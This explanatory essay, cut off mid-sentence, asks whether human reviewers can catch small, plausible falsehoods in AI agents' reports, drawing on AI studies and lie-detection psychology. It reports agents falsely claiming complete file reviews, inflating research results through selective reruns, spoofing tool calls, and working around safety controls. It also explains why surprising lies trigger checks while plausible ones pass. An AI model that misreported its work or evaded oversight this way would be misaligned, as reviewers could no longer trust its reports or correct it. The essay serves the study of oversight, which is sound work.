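# Can human overseers catch small, plausible falsehoods from AI systems?

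## What counts as low-grade deception by an AI system, and who is meant to catch it?

Low-grade deception uses statements that are close to the truth, fit what the listener already expects, or both. It has become a practical problem with AI systems because people now give them long tasks, such as writing software or running experiments, and often learn what happened only from the system's own report. Whoever reads that report has to decide whether to believe it. A common worry is that readers will catch a glaring falsehood, because it makes them look again, but miss a small, plausible one. Psychologists have studied lying for decades, but nearly always with human liars. Research on how people handle false statements from machines is much newer.

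Suppose an AI research agent (a language model that can run programs and carry out multi-step tasks by itself) has trained a model and reports its score on a 100-point test. The agent's reviewer has seen similar models and expects a score of about 82, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The true score is 79. The agent could report 79, or it could report 83, a small misstatement, or 97, a blatant one.

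The true score of 79 is mildly disappointing, one standard deviation below what the reviewer expects, while the false score of 83 is only a third of a standard deviation above. If the reviewer's expectations follow a bell curve, 83 looks about one and a half times as likely as 79. On the same curve, fewer than one honest result in a million would reach 97, which is five standard deviations above the expected score.

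### Size, surprise and checkability

A misstatement is a false or misleading statement, whether or not the speaker knows it. Deception means causing, or trying to cause, a false belief. Intentions are hard to establish in an AI system, so a workable criterion is that the system deceives when it makes a claim despite having evidence that the claim is false, or when it selects truths so that they mislead. A blatant lie is a false statement that openly conflicts with what the listener expects or already knows.

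The size of a lie is how far the statement is from the truth, and its surprise is how far the statement is from what the listener expects. Talk of "small lies" tends to confuse the two. The last two rows of the table change the true score to separate size from surprise.

| True score | Reported score | Size (points) | Surprise (standard deviations from 82) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79 | 79 | 0 | 1.0 |
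| 79 | 83 | 4 | 0.3 |
| 79 | 97 | 18 | 5.0 |
| 61 | 82 | 21 | 0 |
| 96 | 97 | 1 | 5.0 |

A reviewer cannot tell how large a falsehood is without knowing the truth, but can react to how surprising a statement is, or more broadly to its prior plausibility, which is how likely it seems before anyone examines evidence about that particular statement. Suppose an agent's training run collapsed to 61 and the agent reports 82. Its error is larger than that of the agent who reports 97 in the original example, yet the reviewer has no reason to check. An agent with a real breakthrough of 96 who rounds it to 97 is off by one point and will probably face a full audit.

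Checkability is a third property, distinct from size and surprise. If the test program wrote its result to a log that the agent cannot alter, the reviewer can open the log, read 79, and reject a reported 83 as surely as a reported 97. This is an exact check, meaning a comparison with a reliable record that settles whether the statement is true. Size matters when the check is rougher. If a rerun of the test gives 80, with a couple of points of random variation, the reviewer can rule out 97 but can only doubt 83. Surprise affects whether the reviewer opens the log in the first place.

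### False, and known to be false

The log shows that 83 is wrong, but not that the agent knew it was wrong. The agent may have read the wrong line or carried over a figure from an earlier run.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (*Telling FIBS*, October 2026) define a "knowing falsehood" as a statement that the model believes is false. They set aside intent and exclude statements that are true but misleading. They accept the odd consequence that a knowing falsehood may be true. For example, if a scoring bug had logged a real score of 83 as 79, an agent that trusted the log but reported 83 would have stated a knowing falsehood, even though 83 was the correct score.

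Everything then hangs on what it means for a model to believe something. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept any of three kinds of evidence:

- The text in front of the model contains clear evidence, such as a tool result that gives the score as 79.
- The model says one thing under pressure and the opposite once the researcher removes the pressure and changes as little else as possible. An agent might report 83 when told that low scores end the project, and 79 when nobody has told it so.
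- The model did well in training on material that it could predict only by taking the fact as true.

Where the evidence is in the text itself, they call the falsehood contextual, and anyone who reads the whole transcript can find it. They call all other cases introspective, and for those the transcript may not be enough. In one of their tests, two models deny having the same hidden goal. Researchers had trained that goal into only one of them, so identical words are a lie from one model and honest from the other. (Probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, told the two apart almost perfectly.)

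The contextual criterion is sensible for building a data set. Using it to judge a particular agent seems a little hasty, because an agent that skimmed past one line in a very long log would count as believing that line. A reviewer who only wants the right score needs to know that 83 is false, but someone deciding whether to keep using the agent also needs to know whether the error was a slip.

Other researchers drop the requirement of knowledge. In *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025), Zhan, Xu and colleagues distinguish intentional deception, in which a deceiver manipulates another's beliefs for an ulterior goal, from "banal" deception, in which the system has no such goal and the false belief arises from the setting and the user's own mental shortcuts. In their survey of 220 people about ChatGPT, the problems users most often reported were over-simplified answers (54%) and outdated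 ones (42%). A survey of this kind cannot count the misstatements that users failed to notice.

### What current systems do

The closest documented match to the running example comes from the research group Epoch AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them to invent a training technique that would beat a strong baseline. Epoch compared their techniques with a recent human invention that neither model had seen. Sol's technique achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after adjusting for how much it slowed training, and Fable 5's brought no improvement, but both models' write-ups implied success.

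Training runs vary at random, so a researcher who repeats nearly the same run many times and keeps the best result can make a useless method look good. Both models did this, and their transcripts show they recognized that it would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and for only some of the measures, and Sol's write-up omitted them. Both write-ups also described their mechanisms at length, although the mechanisms did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work that the models' own reasoning shows they had drawn on.

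Owen and Bye say the write-ups were not directly untrue, and they leave open whether the cause was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherence. Much of what they found would therefore fall outside the definition of a knowing falsehood, which does not cover omissions. That behavior fits the broader sense of deception well, since the models had the facts in their transcripts and chose which ones to report.

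The same overstatement can come from poor judgement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's November 2026 document on Claude Mythos 5.2. In it, Anthropic notes from a biological-risk testing exercise that the model overestimates how new a minor variation on existing work is, and treats this as bad calibration. A reader who had only the sentence "this method is new" could not tell whether the model was being deceptive or had misjudged the method.

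Overclaimed completion is easier to measure, because agents leave a record of what they did. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files, for instance to decide whether a payments service was ready to ship, and compared each final report with the transcript. They used a lenient standard, counting a file as read if a single line unique to it had reached the agent. Even so, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the report misled the user, either by claiming a full review (52.8%) or by not mentioning the gap (27.5%). The balance between the two varied by model. Fable 5 falsely claimed a full review in 74% of its incomplete runs and failed to mention the gap in 2%, while the figures for Grok 4.6 were 10% and 66%.

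"I have reviewed all the files" is what the user hoped to read, so it is hardly surprising, but it may be far from true. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and runs with a false claim of full review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for runs that touched every file. These rates should not be taken to represent agent work in general, because they come from only five scenarios, which the researchers deliberately made demanding because simpler ones did not reliably bring out the behaviour.

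Agents also report actions they never took. Smyth and colleagues cite OpenAI's o3 model, which did this in 2025. OpenAI attributed the behavior to graders that had rewarded attempts for looking successful. They also cite a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face while trying to game a test. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts from that incident showed clear evidence of spoofed tool calls (faked records of actions), so an exact check needs a record that the agent cannot write to.

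Developers have begun to publish their own rates in system cards, which report their tests of new models. Anthropic (2026) released one in June with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the card puts the share of dishonest code summaries at 4.6%, down from 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. The card also covers 886 real sessions inside the company. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) reports that the failures in those sessions included skipping checks that would have taken almost no effort and presenting guesses as facts.

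The trend since then is mixed. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) found Mythos 5.1 less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had completed a task, but also less honest under pressure, because it more often followed instructions to state things it knew were false when it judged the harm to be low. Monitoring of the company's internal use also caught the model working around safety controls, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. These cases, and a few in which it launched helper agents with permission checks switched off, made up less than 0.01% of monitored outputs.

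These figures depend heavily on what the tester counts. Sonnet 4.6 had a 65.2% rate of dishonest code summaries. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, citing another Anthropic card, reports that the same model scored 89.1% for honesty on MASK, a test that pressures models to assert what they believe to be false. A model's tendency to lie under pressure may be fairly separate from its tendency to misreport its own work without any.

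### Who does the checking

A monitor is a person who reviews an AI system's statements or work and can question, reject or report them. The largest group is ordinary users reading the answers to their own requests. Code reviewers read a proposed change, often with the agent's own summary at the top, before it enters a product. Paid raters compare a model's answers, and developers train on their preferences. Anthropic describes crowd workers who do this and also run safety evaluations and adversarial tests. Safety staff watch how models behave when used inside the company, and outside testers add their own assessments.

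A rater's mistake can have wider effects than a user's because ratings shape how the model is trained. If raters prefer a report that claims a complete review to one that admits a gap, training will favour such claims. Smyth and colleagues suggest this as one explanation for overclaiming, and cite research in which training on human feedback made models more convincing without a matching improvement in correctness. They did not test whether this process caused the behaviour they measured.

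Most of what psychologists know about catching lies comes from experiments on people in a rather different position from an AI system's overseer. In a typical experiment, the judge watches or reads statements by strangers, knows that some (often half) are lies, must label each one, and cannot look anything up. The code reviewer has not been warned that the system's summary may be false, and is reading to find out whether the code works. The reviewer also has no face or voice to go on, and has used the same system for months, long enough to form a habit of trusting it or not. Experiments on users of AI advisors come closer to the reviewer's position.

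The reviewer's large advantage over the judge is access to records, but using them takes time. Owen and Bye could not take the models' results at face value and had to check each one, which they think undercuts the value of handing research to an AI. Monitors who see only the finished product are worse off. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* reports that scientists at Carnegie Mellon University and US national laboratories found integrity defects in 114 of the 135 AI-generated papers they assessed, and presents the result as a sign that checking the final manuscript can do little.

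Some misstatements show up only over time. In *LH-Deception*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated a consulting project of 14 linked tasks. One AI agent did the work, another supervised it, and an automated auditor read the whole history afterwards. Random events added pressure, from a gap in the survey data to the loss of all the research results. Across 11 models, deception rose with pressure, and some of it was a chain of misrepresentations that no single exchange would have revealed. The study offers evidence on how such statements arise, but because the supervisor was an AI, it did not test how well people would catch them.

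### How to score a monitor

A monitor's hit rate is the share of lies that it judges to be lies, and its false-alarm rate is the share of truths that it judges to be lies. Neither rate means much without the other, since a monitor that calls every statement a lie has a perfect hit rate. How far anyone should trust an accusation also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all statements that are deceptive.

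A monitor who catches 60% of deceptive reports and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones is six times as likely to flag a deceptive report as an honest one. This figure is called the likelihood ratio. If half of 1,000 reports are deceptive, as in many experiments, the monitor would raise 300 correct flags and 50 false ones, so 86% of the flags would be correct. If the base rate of deception is 5%, the monitor would raise 30 correct flags and 95 false ones, so only 24% would be correct, although the monitor's skill has not changed.

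Real base rates vary enormously with the behaviour and the setting. In the file-review tests, 55% of all runs, including complete ones, ended in a misleading report, though no one established how many of those reports were knowingly misleading. Monitoring of Anthropic's internal use found workarounds in fewer than one in 10,000 outputs, a figure that excludes any cases the monitoring missed. If one report in 10,000 were deceptive, the same monitor would raise about a thousand false alarms for each deceptive report and would still miss 40% of the deceptive reports.

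## How well do people tell lies from truths when they have only the speaker to go on?

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled 206 documents in which 24,483 judges assessed statements by 4,435 human speakers. On average, the judges were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They recognized 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths. A monitor who caught 60% of deceptive reports and wrongly flagged 10% of honest ones would be far better than these judges.

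In a typical study, 41 people each judged 16 statements, each from a different stranger and a little under a minute long. About two-thirds of the groups of judges watched video with sound, and nearly nine in ten groups judged equal numbers of lies and truths. Bond and DePaulo left out studies in which the judges had training, knew the speaker, or had an aid such as a polygraph record.

Accuracy hardly changed with whether judges saw, heard or read the speaker. Judges who saw the speaker without sound scored 50.5%, those who heard only the voice 53%, and those who had both 54%. In experiments that compared formats directly, people who read a transcript did about as well as people who heard the speaker. These results suggest that a face and a voice would add little for someone who has only an AI system's written report.

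Bond and DePaulo coded twelve features of each study, including the speaker's motivation and time to prepare. They did not code how large or surprising each lie was, so the 54% accuracy figure cannot show whether small lies are harder to catch than blatant ones.

### What a verdict of "lie" is worth

The percentage of correct judgments depends both on how well judges can tell lies from truths and on how ready they are to say "lie". Psychologists separate the two with a measure called d′ ("d-prime"). In the model behind it, every statement gives the judge some impression of dishonesty, these impressions follow a bell curve, and the judge says "lie" whenever the impression passes a threshold. Lies leave a slightly stronger impression on average, and d′ is the difference between the average impressions left by lies and by truths, in standard deviations.

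The judges called 47% of lies "lies", so their threshold was 0.08 standard deviations above the average lie. They called 39% of truths "lies", so the same threshold was 0.28 standard deviations above the average truth. The difference, 0.20, is d′. (Bond and DePaulo calculated d′ for each of 207 groups of judges and got a mean of 0.24.) With a d′ of 0.20, someone shown one lie and one truth side by side would pick out the lie about 56% of the time. The monitor with the 60% hit rate and 10% false-alarm rate has a d′ of about 1.5.

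People judge 47% of lies and 39% of truths to be lies, so a "lie" verdict has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. If 50 of 1,000 reports were deceptive, a monitor with this much skill would flag about 394 reports, of which about 24 would be deceptive. That is 6% of the flags, compared with 5% if reports were flagged at random. A "truth" verdict would lower the chance of deception only from 5% to about 4.4%.

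Bond and DePaulo also give a higher figure, a d of about 0.40, and point out that this is larger than most effects in social psychology. But this figure depends on how many statements each judge saw. The judges believed 61% of truths and 53% of lies, a gap of 8 percentage points. To get d, Bond and DePaulo divided gaps like this one by the spread of scores across judges, and each judge's score is an average over several statements. If a judge sees eight truths, luck alone will make the score vary by about 17 points, and 8 divided by 17 is a little under 0.5. If each judge had seen a hundred truths and a hundred lies, luck would have accounted for only about 5 points and d could have reached 1.6, even though the judges would have been no better at assessing any single statement. The 0.40 is good evidence that people have some ability to detect lies, but the 0.20 is the relevant figure for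 someone deciding whether to believe a particular statement.

A more recent data set gives an even lower estimate. *Is It the Judge, the Sender, or Just the Individual Message?* (Volz, Reinhard and Müller, 2023) reanalysed more than 45,000 judgments of videos in which 80 students and staff at Miami University each made four statements. Each speaker praised and criticised both someone they liked and someone they disliked, so two of the four statements were lies. Almost 3,000 judges each watched 16 of the statements. *Are some people better liars, or are some lies more convincing?* (Young, 2023) reports that the judges were right about 51% of the time, believing 71% of the truths and 69% of the lies. That gives a d′ of about 0.06 and a likelihood ratio of less than 1.1.

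Every speaker told both truths and lies, so Volz and colleagues could separate the effect of the speaker from that of the message. Differences between messages explained 21% of the variation in whether a judgment was correct, but most of that (16.8%) was due to whether the message was true. Judges who believe most of what they hear will be right about most truths and wrong about most lies. Speakers did not differ in how easily judges could tell their truths from their lies. According to Young, some speakers were slightly more believable than others whether or not they were lying, which makes their truths easier to judge correctly and their lies harder.

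### Experts, confidence and individual judges

An organization that hired experts as monitors would probably not get better judges of lies and truths. Bond and DePaulo found 19 studies in which experts, such as police officers, psychiatrists and auditors, judged the same statements as other people. The experts did no better, and if anything very slightly worse. Across the whole literature, experts were a little more sceptical, calling 52% of statements true, compared with 56% for other judges. But such scepticism leads judges to reject more truths as well as more lies.

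Ordinary judges barely differ in accuracy either. Volz and colleagues found that differences between judges explained 12% of the variation in whether they said "lie" or "truth" and 46% of the variation in confidence, but less than 0.01% of the variation in accuracy. Some judges were more trusting or more confident than others, but neither trait made them more accurate. *It's the deceiver, not the receiver* reports the same lack of individual differences among judges, even when they heard the statements in a foreign language, though it gives the speaker a larger role than Volz and colleagues do.

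Judges' confidence is also a poor guide to their accuracy. *Deception detection research*, a review by the philosopher Graham, cites an earlier meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) by DePaulo and colleagues that covered 2,972 judges and found no correlation between confidence and accuracy. Confidence may still carry a little information, since the same line of work found that judges felt more confident after hearing a truth than after hearing a lie, whichever verdict they gave.

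### Wrong cues or weak cues?

People could fail to tell lies from truths because they look for the wrong signs, or because liars give few signs. If people are looking for the wrong signs, training should help a lot.

Some evidence that people rely on the wrong cues comes from a survey across 75 countries, described by Graham, in which 64% of people said they could tell that someone was lying because liars avert their gaze. This belief appears to be false. In 2003 DePaulo and colleagues combined 120 studies of 158 possible cues, from fidgeting to the amount of detail in a story, and found that most, including gaze aversion, had little or no relation to lying. Even the better cues are statistical tendencies across many speakers. Graham, borrowing a comparison from the communication researcher Timothy Levine, notes that men are taller than women on average, but knowing which of two people is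 taller does not settle which is the man, and that even the best cues to lying are less informative than height is in this example.

However, people may not be swayed by the cues they say they look for. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, compared the behaviours that go with lying with the behaviours that go with being judged a liar. Eye contact correlated only weakly with verdicts of lying (−0.15), while an impression of incompetence correlated strongly (0.59). Across 57 cues, those that correlated more strongly with lying also tended to correlate more strongly with verdicts of lying. When judges misjudged a cue, they mostly overrated it. On average, cues correlated 0.25 with verdicts but only 0.09 with lying.

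Hartwig and Bond then put numbers on the two explanations, using the psychologist Egon Brunswik's "lens model", in which a judge sees the truth only through a set of uncertain cues. If certain errors are independent, the correlation between verdicts and the truth is the product of three quantities:

- how well the cues, in their best combination, predict whether the speaker is lying (0.36)
- how well the cues predict the judges' verdicts, which is partly a matter of how consistently judges use them (0.63)
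- how closely the two sets of predictions match (0.93)

The product is 0.21. Judges already rely on nearly the right cues, so correcting their choice of cues would raise it only to about 0.23. If they also applied the cues with perfect consistency, they would reach 0.36. Cues predict the truth far better in other kinds of judgment that psychologists have studied this way, with an average correlation of 0.80. If cues predicted lying that well, judges who used them as they do now would score about 0.47.

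The 0.93 is uncertain. Hartwig and Bond calculated it by dividing 0.21 by the other two figures, and they note that it would fall to between 0.73 and 0.86 if the errors were slightly correlated, as they are in other fields. Even then, perfect matching would raise the judges' overall score only to about 0.27. A harder problem is that the 0.21 comes from Bond and DePaulo's d of 0.40, which uses a generous yardstick. A single verdict correlates with the truth at only about 0.08 and would also be harder to predict from cues, so it is unclear how using single verdicts would change the match. But the conclusion also has support that doesn't depend on the equation. In 25 groups of speakers for which researchers had measured both kinds of relation, the cues that went with lying and the cues that went with verdicts again agreed closely (a pooled correlation of 0.72).

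Training studies fit the weak-cue explanation. Hartwig and Bond cite an experiment in which people became slightly more accurate whether they were taught real cues or made-up ones. Perhaps any training makes people try harder. The cues may be even weaker than the published figures imply. *Lessons From Pinocchio* uses simulations to argue that small studies and the selective publication of positive results have exaggerated many of those figures. Some researchers still partly blame false beliefs about cues. *Does Biasing Nonverbal Information Deteriorate*, for example, tests whether people do better when told to judge by detail alone.

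*Lie Detection from Multiple Cues* (Hartwig and Bond, 2014) suggests that speakers give more evidence of lying than judges use. It covers 144 groups of speakers for whom researchers had used a statistical formula to predict lying from several cues at once, and it estimates that such formulas would classify about 68% of new statements correctly, compared with 54% for human judges. But researchers build these formulas from many statements made in similar circumstances, knowing which were lies, and a person listening to a stranger has no such record to learn from. Someone who reviews hundreds of reports from the same AI system, and later finds out which were false, might be closer to the researchers' position.

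Bond and DePaulo suggest that lying leaves few traces because most liars are not tormented by guilt. Most lies are small, and the person telling one usually sees it as a harmless exaggeration or omission. In their view, people imagine liars as tormented because they judge other people's lies much more harshly than their own. If so, small lies would be especially hard to detect from a person's manner, although Bond and DePaulo did not test that.

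### Are laboratory lies too trivial?

Many researchers and practitioners reject the 54% figure as an artefact of the laboratory. In a typical experiment, a student tells a lie because the experimenter asked for one, and loses nothing if nobody believes it. The critics argue that a liar with something to lose feels fear or guilt, and that strong emotions show in behaviour. Graham quotes a version of this objection from the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker, that failure in an artificial experiment need not mean failure in ordinary life. She draws an analogy with a brain in a vat, which gets nothing right by perception, though that does not show that people in normal conditions get nothing right.

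Hartwig and Bond found no evidence that the statistical formulas work better on high-stakes lies. The correlation between cues and lying was 0.55 for highly motivated speakers, most of them covering up a crime, and 0.54 for speakers with no special motivation. Neither strong emotion nor being a student made a significant difference. Only 16 of the 144 groups were highly motivated, so the analysis could have missed a modest effect.

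A likely reason is that high stakes affect honest people too. An innocent suspect under interrogation also badly wants the police to believe them, and may be just as frightened as a guilty one. Bond and DePaulo found that motivated speakers looked less honest whether or not they were lying. In experiments that varied motivation directly, motivated speakers' lies were slightly easier to detect. But in a comparison across all studies, adjusted for other differences, accuracy was about 53% with or without motivation.

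The National Communication Association lists three conditions for a realistic test: the researchers know the truth for certain, the speakers decide for themselves whether to lie, and they care whether they are believed. Graham describes an experiment by Levine and colleagues that nearly meets all three. Students played a trivia game for cash with a partner who was secretly working for the researchers. Partway through, the experimenter left to deal with a supposed emergency, and the partner pointed out that the answers were in a folder in the room. In the first version, 30 of 126 students cheated, and 18 of the 30 denied it when an interviewer later asked. Nobody had told these 18 to lie, and they believed the study was federally funded.

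Another 127 students watched 27 of the recorded interviews and correctly classified 56% of the honest denials and 53% of the dishonest ones. The stakes were still lower than in a criminal case, but these lies were real, and the students detected them about as well as participants did in the pooled studies.

| Evidence | Lies judged to be lies | Truths judged to be lies | d′ | Likelihood ratio of "lie" |
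|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bond and DePaulo, pooled studies | 47% | 39% | 0.20 | 1.2 |
| Volz and colleagues, praise and criticism | 31% | 29% | 0.06 | 1.1 |
| Levine's experiment, denials of cheating | 53% | 44% | 0.23 | 1.2 |

The judges also watched confessions, including false ones that the researchers had asked honest students to record. They judged 95% of the true confessions correctly but only 12% of the false ones. People rarely admit to cheating when they have not cheated, so the judges believed nearly everyone who confessed. They seem to have relied on what the speaker said and what reason the speaker could have for saying it.

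The other half of the objection, that people can investigate outside the laboratory, is harder to answer. Bond and DePaulo concede that experimenters have removed much of what people normally rely on, including time, knowledge of the speaker's motives and the chance to gather more information. The even mix of lies and truths is also artificial, and *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) addresses this in a reanalysis of their data.

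Graham reports that when Park and colleagues asked 202 American students in 2002 how they had discovered a lie, only 2% cited the liar's behaviour at the time. Far more had heard the truth from a third party (32%), found physical evidence (18%), obtained a confession (14%) or used a combination of methods (31%). Most discoveries came at least a day after the lie. The study includes only lies that people eventually uncovered, so it doesn't measure how many went undetected.

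For a reviewer of AI work, the 54% is best read as an estimate of what a report's confident or hesitant tone can reveal. It doesn't measure what the reviewer could find by opening the log. People may underestimate how much such outside evidence matters. In 2015 Masip and Herrero put Park's questions to 22 Spanish police officers and 22 members of the public, and both groups said they had mostly discovered lies through outside information. But when asked beforehand how lies can be detected, they had named the liar's behaviour more than twice as often as any other kind of evidence.

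## Why do people believe by default, and what makes them stop?

Outside evidence exposes most of the lies that people discover, but it helps only people who look for it. A reviewer who never doubts the score of 83 has no reason to open the log. In 2014, the communication researcher Timothy Levine published truth-default theory to explain when people start to doubt what they are told. He based it on research with human speakers.

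The truth-default is a state in which a listener believes a statement without considering that it might be false. It differs from truth bias, the tendency to judge more statements true than the evidence warrants. A listener who is asked to judge whether a statement is true or a lie has left the truth-default, because they now have to consider that it might be false, but they may still show truth bias.

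In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, Levine traces the idea that people believe by default to an experiment published with Steven McCornack in 1990, in which even highly suspicious participants leaned towards belief. Levine at first blamed flawed or lazy thinking, but later saw belief as sensible, because most people are honest most of the time and nobody could check everything they hear. As an example, Levine's essay *When to believe lies* points out that few readers will have wondered whether Levine really wrote the book it mentions before the text raises the question.

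The psychologist Daniel Gilbert had argued that people cannot help believing a statement at first and can reject it only afterwards. Levine drew on Gilbert's work but makes a weaker claim, that people usually don't think to doubt a statement.

### From belief to suspicion and back

The theory describes a sequence, which *The Brunswik Lens Model*, a paper on deception and autism, summarises with two thresholds:

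1. The listener passively believes the speaker.
2. A trigger occurs, meaning an event that could make the listener consider deception.
3. If the trigger is strong enough, or several triggers add up, the listener becomes suspicious. A weaker trigger changes nothing.
4. The suspicious listener examines the message and searches for evidence, in memory or elsewhere.
5. If the evidence passes a second threshold, the listener concludes that the speaker lied. If it doesn't, belief returns.

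When someone doubts a claim and then goes back to believing it, the renewed belief is only as reliable as the checking they did in between. A reviewer who briefly doubts the score of 83, rereads the agent's report and finds it consistent will believe it again, even though rereading the report gave them no new evidence about the score.

Levine's 2014 list has five main triggers. The table applies them to the agent whose true score is 79 and whose reviewer expects about 82.

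| Trigger | Would a reported 83 set it off? | Would a reported 97? |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker seems to have a motive to lie | Only if the reviewer thinks about what a good score would gain the agent | Only if the reviewer thinks about what a good score would gain the agent |
| The speaker's manner seems dishonest | Hardly, as a written report has no face or voice | Hardly, as a written report has no face or voice |
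| The message doesn't hang together | Only if other figures in the report conflict with it | Probably, unless the agent has inflated the other figures too |
| The message conflicts with what the listener knows | No | Yes |
| A third party warns of deception | Only if someone gives a warning | Only if someone gives a warning |

On this reading, the theory supports the common worry about small, plausible falsehoods, but how surprising a falsehood is matters more than how large it is. If anything makes the reviewer suspicious of a reported 83, it will probably be a warning or a visible motive.

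An apparent motive to lie doesn't always make people doubt a statement. *How Information on a Motive to Lie Influences CBCA-Based Ratings* describes an experiment with three statements about sexual harassment. Most participants who had no background information believed all three. Information suggesting a motive to lie made participants more doubtful, except when the statement scored highly on features that assessors associate with real experience, such as rich detail. Language models can produce rich detail about work they never did, so a motive may not be enough to make a reader doubt a detailed report.

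The psychologist Chris Street (2015) objects in *ALIED* that Levine's list of triggers is open-ended. If anything that leads someone to suspect a lie counts as a trigger, the theory can explain every case afterwards but predict few in advance. The objection is fair, though it applies less to the individual triggers, which researchers can introduce or remove.

### How often do people think about lying unprompted?

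For decades, researchers asked participants whether a speaker was lying without checking whether participants would have wondered about it themselves. David Clare, then Levine's doctoral student, tested whether they would. Clare's dissertation, *Outcome Relevant Involvement as a Motivation for Spontaneous Veracity Judgment* (2014), reports the design and results of two experiments, and Clare's article *Documenting the Truth-Default* (2019) is about how rarely people assess honesty unprompted.

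In one study, 72 people watched recorded interviews in which speakers talked about their own lives. They wrote down their thoughts either before or after answering a direct question about honesty. Coders counted every thought that touched on truthfulness, whether it was "she seems honest" or "he's making this up". People who had not yet been asked about honesty mentioned it for 4.23% of messages, compared with 23.93% for those who had. With 16 messages in each interview, that is less than one message per interview compared with nearly four.

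In the other experiment, 68 people interviewed someone face to face and reported their thoughts aloud. They mentioned honesty for fewer than 1% of messages when they hadn't been asked to rate the speaker's honesty, and for only 8.46% when they had just rated it.

The third experiment in Clare's dissertation tested whether people become more watchful when the outcome matters to them. In it, 186 undergraduates watched a ten-minute job interview. Some believed the applicant wanted a job as a research assistant, which would hardly affect them. Others believed the applicant wanted a seat on a student advisory board, which might affect them. The two groups listed almost the same number of thoughts about honesty, averaging 0.72 per person in the first group and 0.81 in the second. This is weak evidence that stakes don't matter, because even the second group rated the outcome as only moderately important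 to them.

Lists of thoughts are a crude measure. On a questionnaire, students who had received no warning scored 5.3 out of 7 for having considered the applicant's honesty, which suggests much more vigilance than their lists do. The two measures correlated at only 0.33, and Clare doubts that either is very good. The questionnaire may have made people think of honesty when they hadn't before. The difference between people who had faced a question about honesty and those who hadn't is more convincing, because it appeared in all three experiments.

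Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, points out that psychologists often have an assistant pose as another participant in an experiment, and that real participants almost never suspect it. Their accuracy at detecting this deception is near zero, well below 54%.

Experiments in which researchers ask people "truth or lie?" overstate everyday vigilance, because the question itself prompts people to consider honesty. Suppose a reader considers honesty for 4% of messages and recognizes 47% of the lies among them, the same rate as the judges in Bond and DePaulo's pooled studies. The reader would catch about 2% of all lies. That estimate is too low for blatant lies, which attract more suspicion than other messages, but lies that fit the reader's expectations don't attract this extra suspicion.

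Research on repetition has a similar flaw. People tend to find a statement more believable when they have encountered it before. Jalbert, Schwarz and Newman (2020) note in *Only Half of What I'll Tell You is True* that experiments on this effect often warn participants that some statements are false. Such warnings weaken the effect and are rare in ordinary life.

### How can accuracy rise while the lies get through?

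Because people lean towards belief, they are right about truths more often than about lies. Levine and colleagues named this the veracity effect in 1999, after an idea by Hee Sun Park, then a master's student. It means that a judge's overall accuracy depends on the mix of statements, and Park and Levine put the relation into a formula:

overall accuracy = (share of truths × accuracy on truths) + (share of lies × accuracy on lies)

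Bond and DePaulo's judges correctly classified 61% of truths and 47% of lies. With equal numbers of truths and lies, their overall accuracy is 0.5 × 61% + 0.5 × 47% = 54%. If only 1% of statements were lies, it would be 0.99 × 61% + 0.01 × 47%, or about 61%.

The judges have become no better at telling deceptive reports from honest ones. Among 1,000 reports, 10 of them deceptive, they would still miss about 5 deceptive reports and wrongly flag 386 honest ones. The table compares them with a reader who believes everything and with the much better monitor who catches 60% of deceptive reports and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones.

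| Reader | Accuracy at 50% lies | Accuracy at 1% lies | Deceptive reports caught, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bond and DePaulo's average judge | 54% | 61% | 5 |
| Believes everything | 50% | 99% | 0 |
| Catches 60%, wrongly flags 10% | 75% | 90% | 6 |

When lies are rare, believing every statement gives the highest score of the three but catches no lies. An organization that ranked its monitors by overall accuracy would therefore reward those who had stopped checking. In *Deception and Deception Detection*, Levine gives the same reason for not averaging accuracy across truths and lies, and for not applying an accuracy figure from one mix of statements to another. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* applies this reasoning to Bond and DePaulo's data.

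The formula describes a straight line only if accuracy on truths and accuracy on lies stay the same as the proportion of lies changes. That assumption is reasonable when people cannot tell how common lies are, but less clearly so when they know or think they know.

### Is belief a default or an informed guess?

Street proposes a different explanation of the truth bias. People judge a statement partly from information about that statement, such as a confession or the amount of detail, and partly from general knowledge, for instance that most people tell the truth or that salespeople often don't. The less they can learn from the specific information, the more they rely on general knowledge. On this view, truth bias is an informed guess, and people who expect lies should lean just as readily towards judging a statement a lie.

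Street, Bischof and colleagues (2015), in *Inferring Others' Hidden Thoughts*, tested this with invented speakers to control how informative each cue was. They told 80 participants about trivia players who had all denied cheating. Over 40 trials, each participant learned how often each of four cues, such as a higher-pitched voice, went with an honest denial. The rates ranged from 20% to 80%. The researchers then told half of the participants that the game was easy, so most players had no need to cheat, and the other half that it was so hard that most successful players must have cheated.

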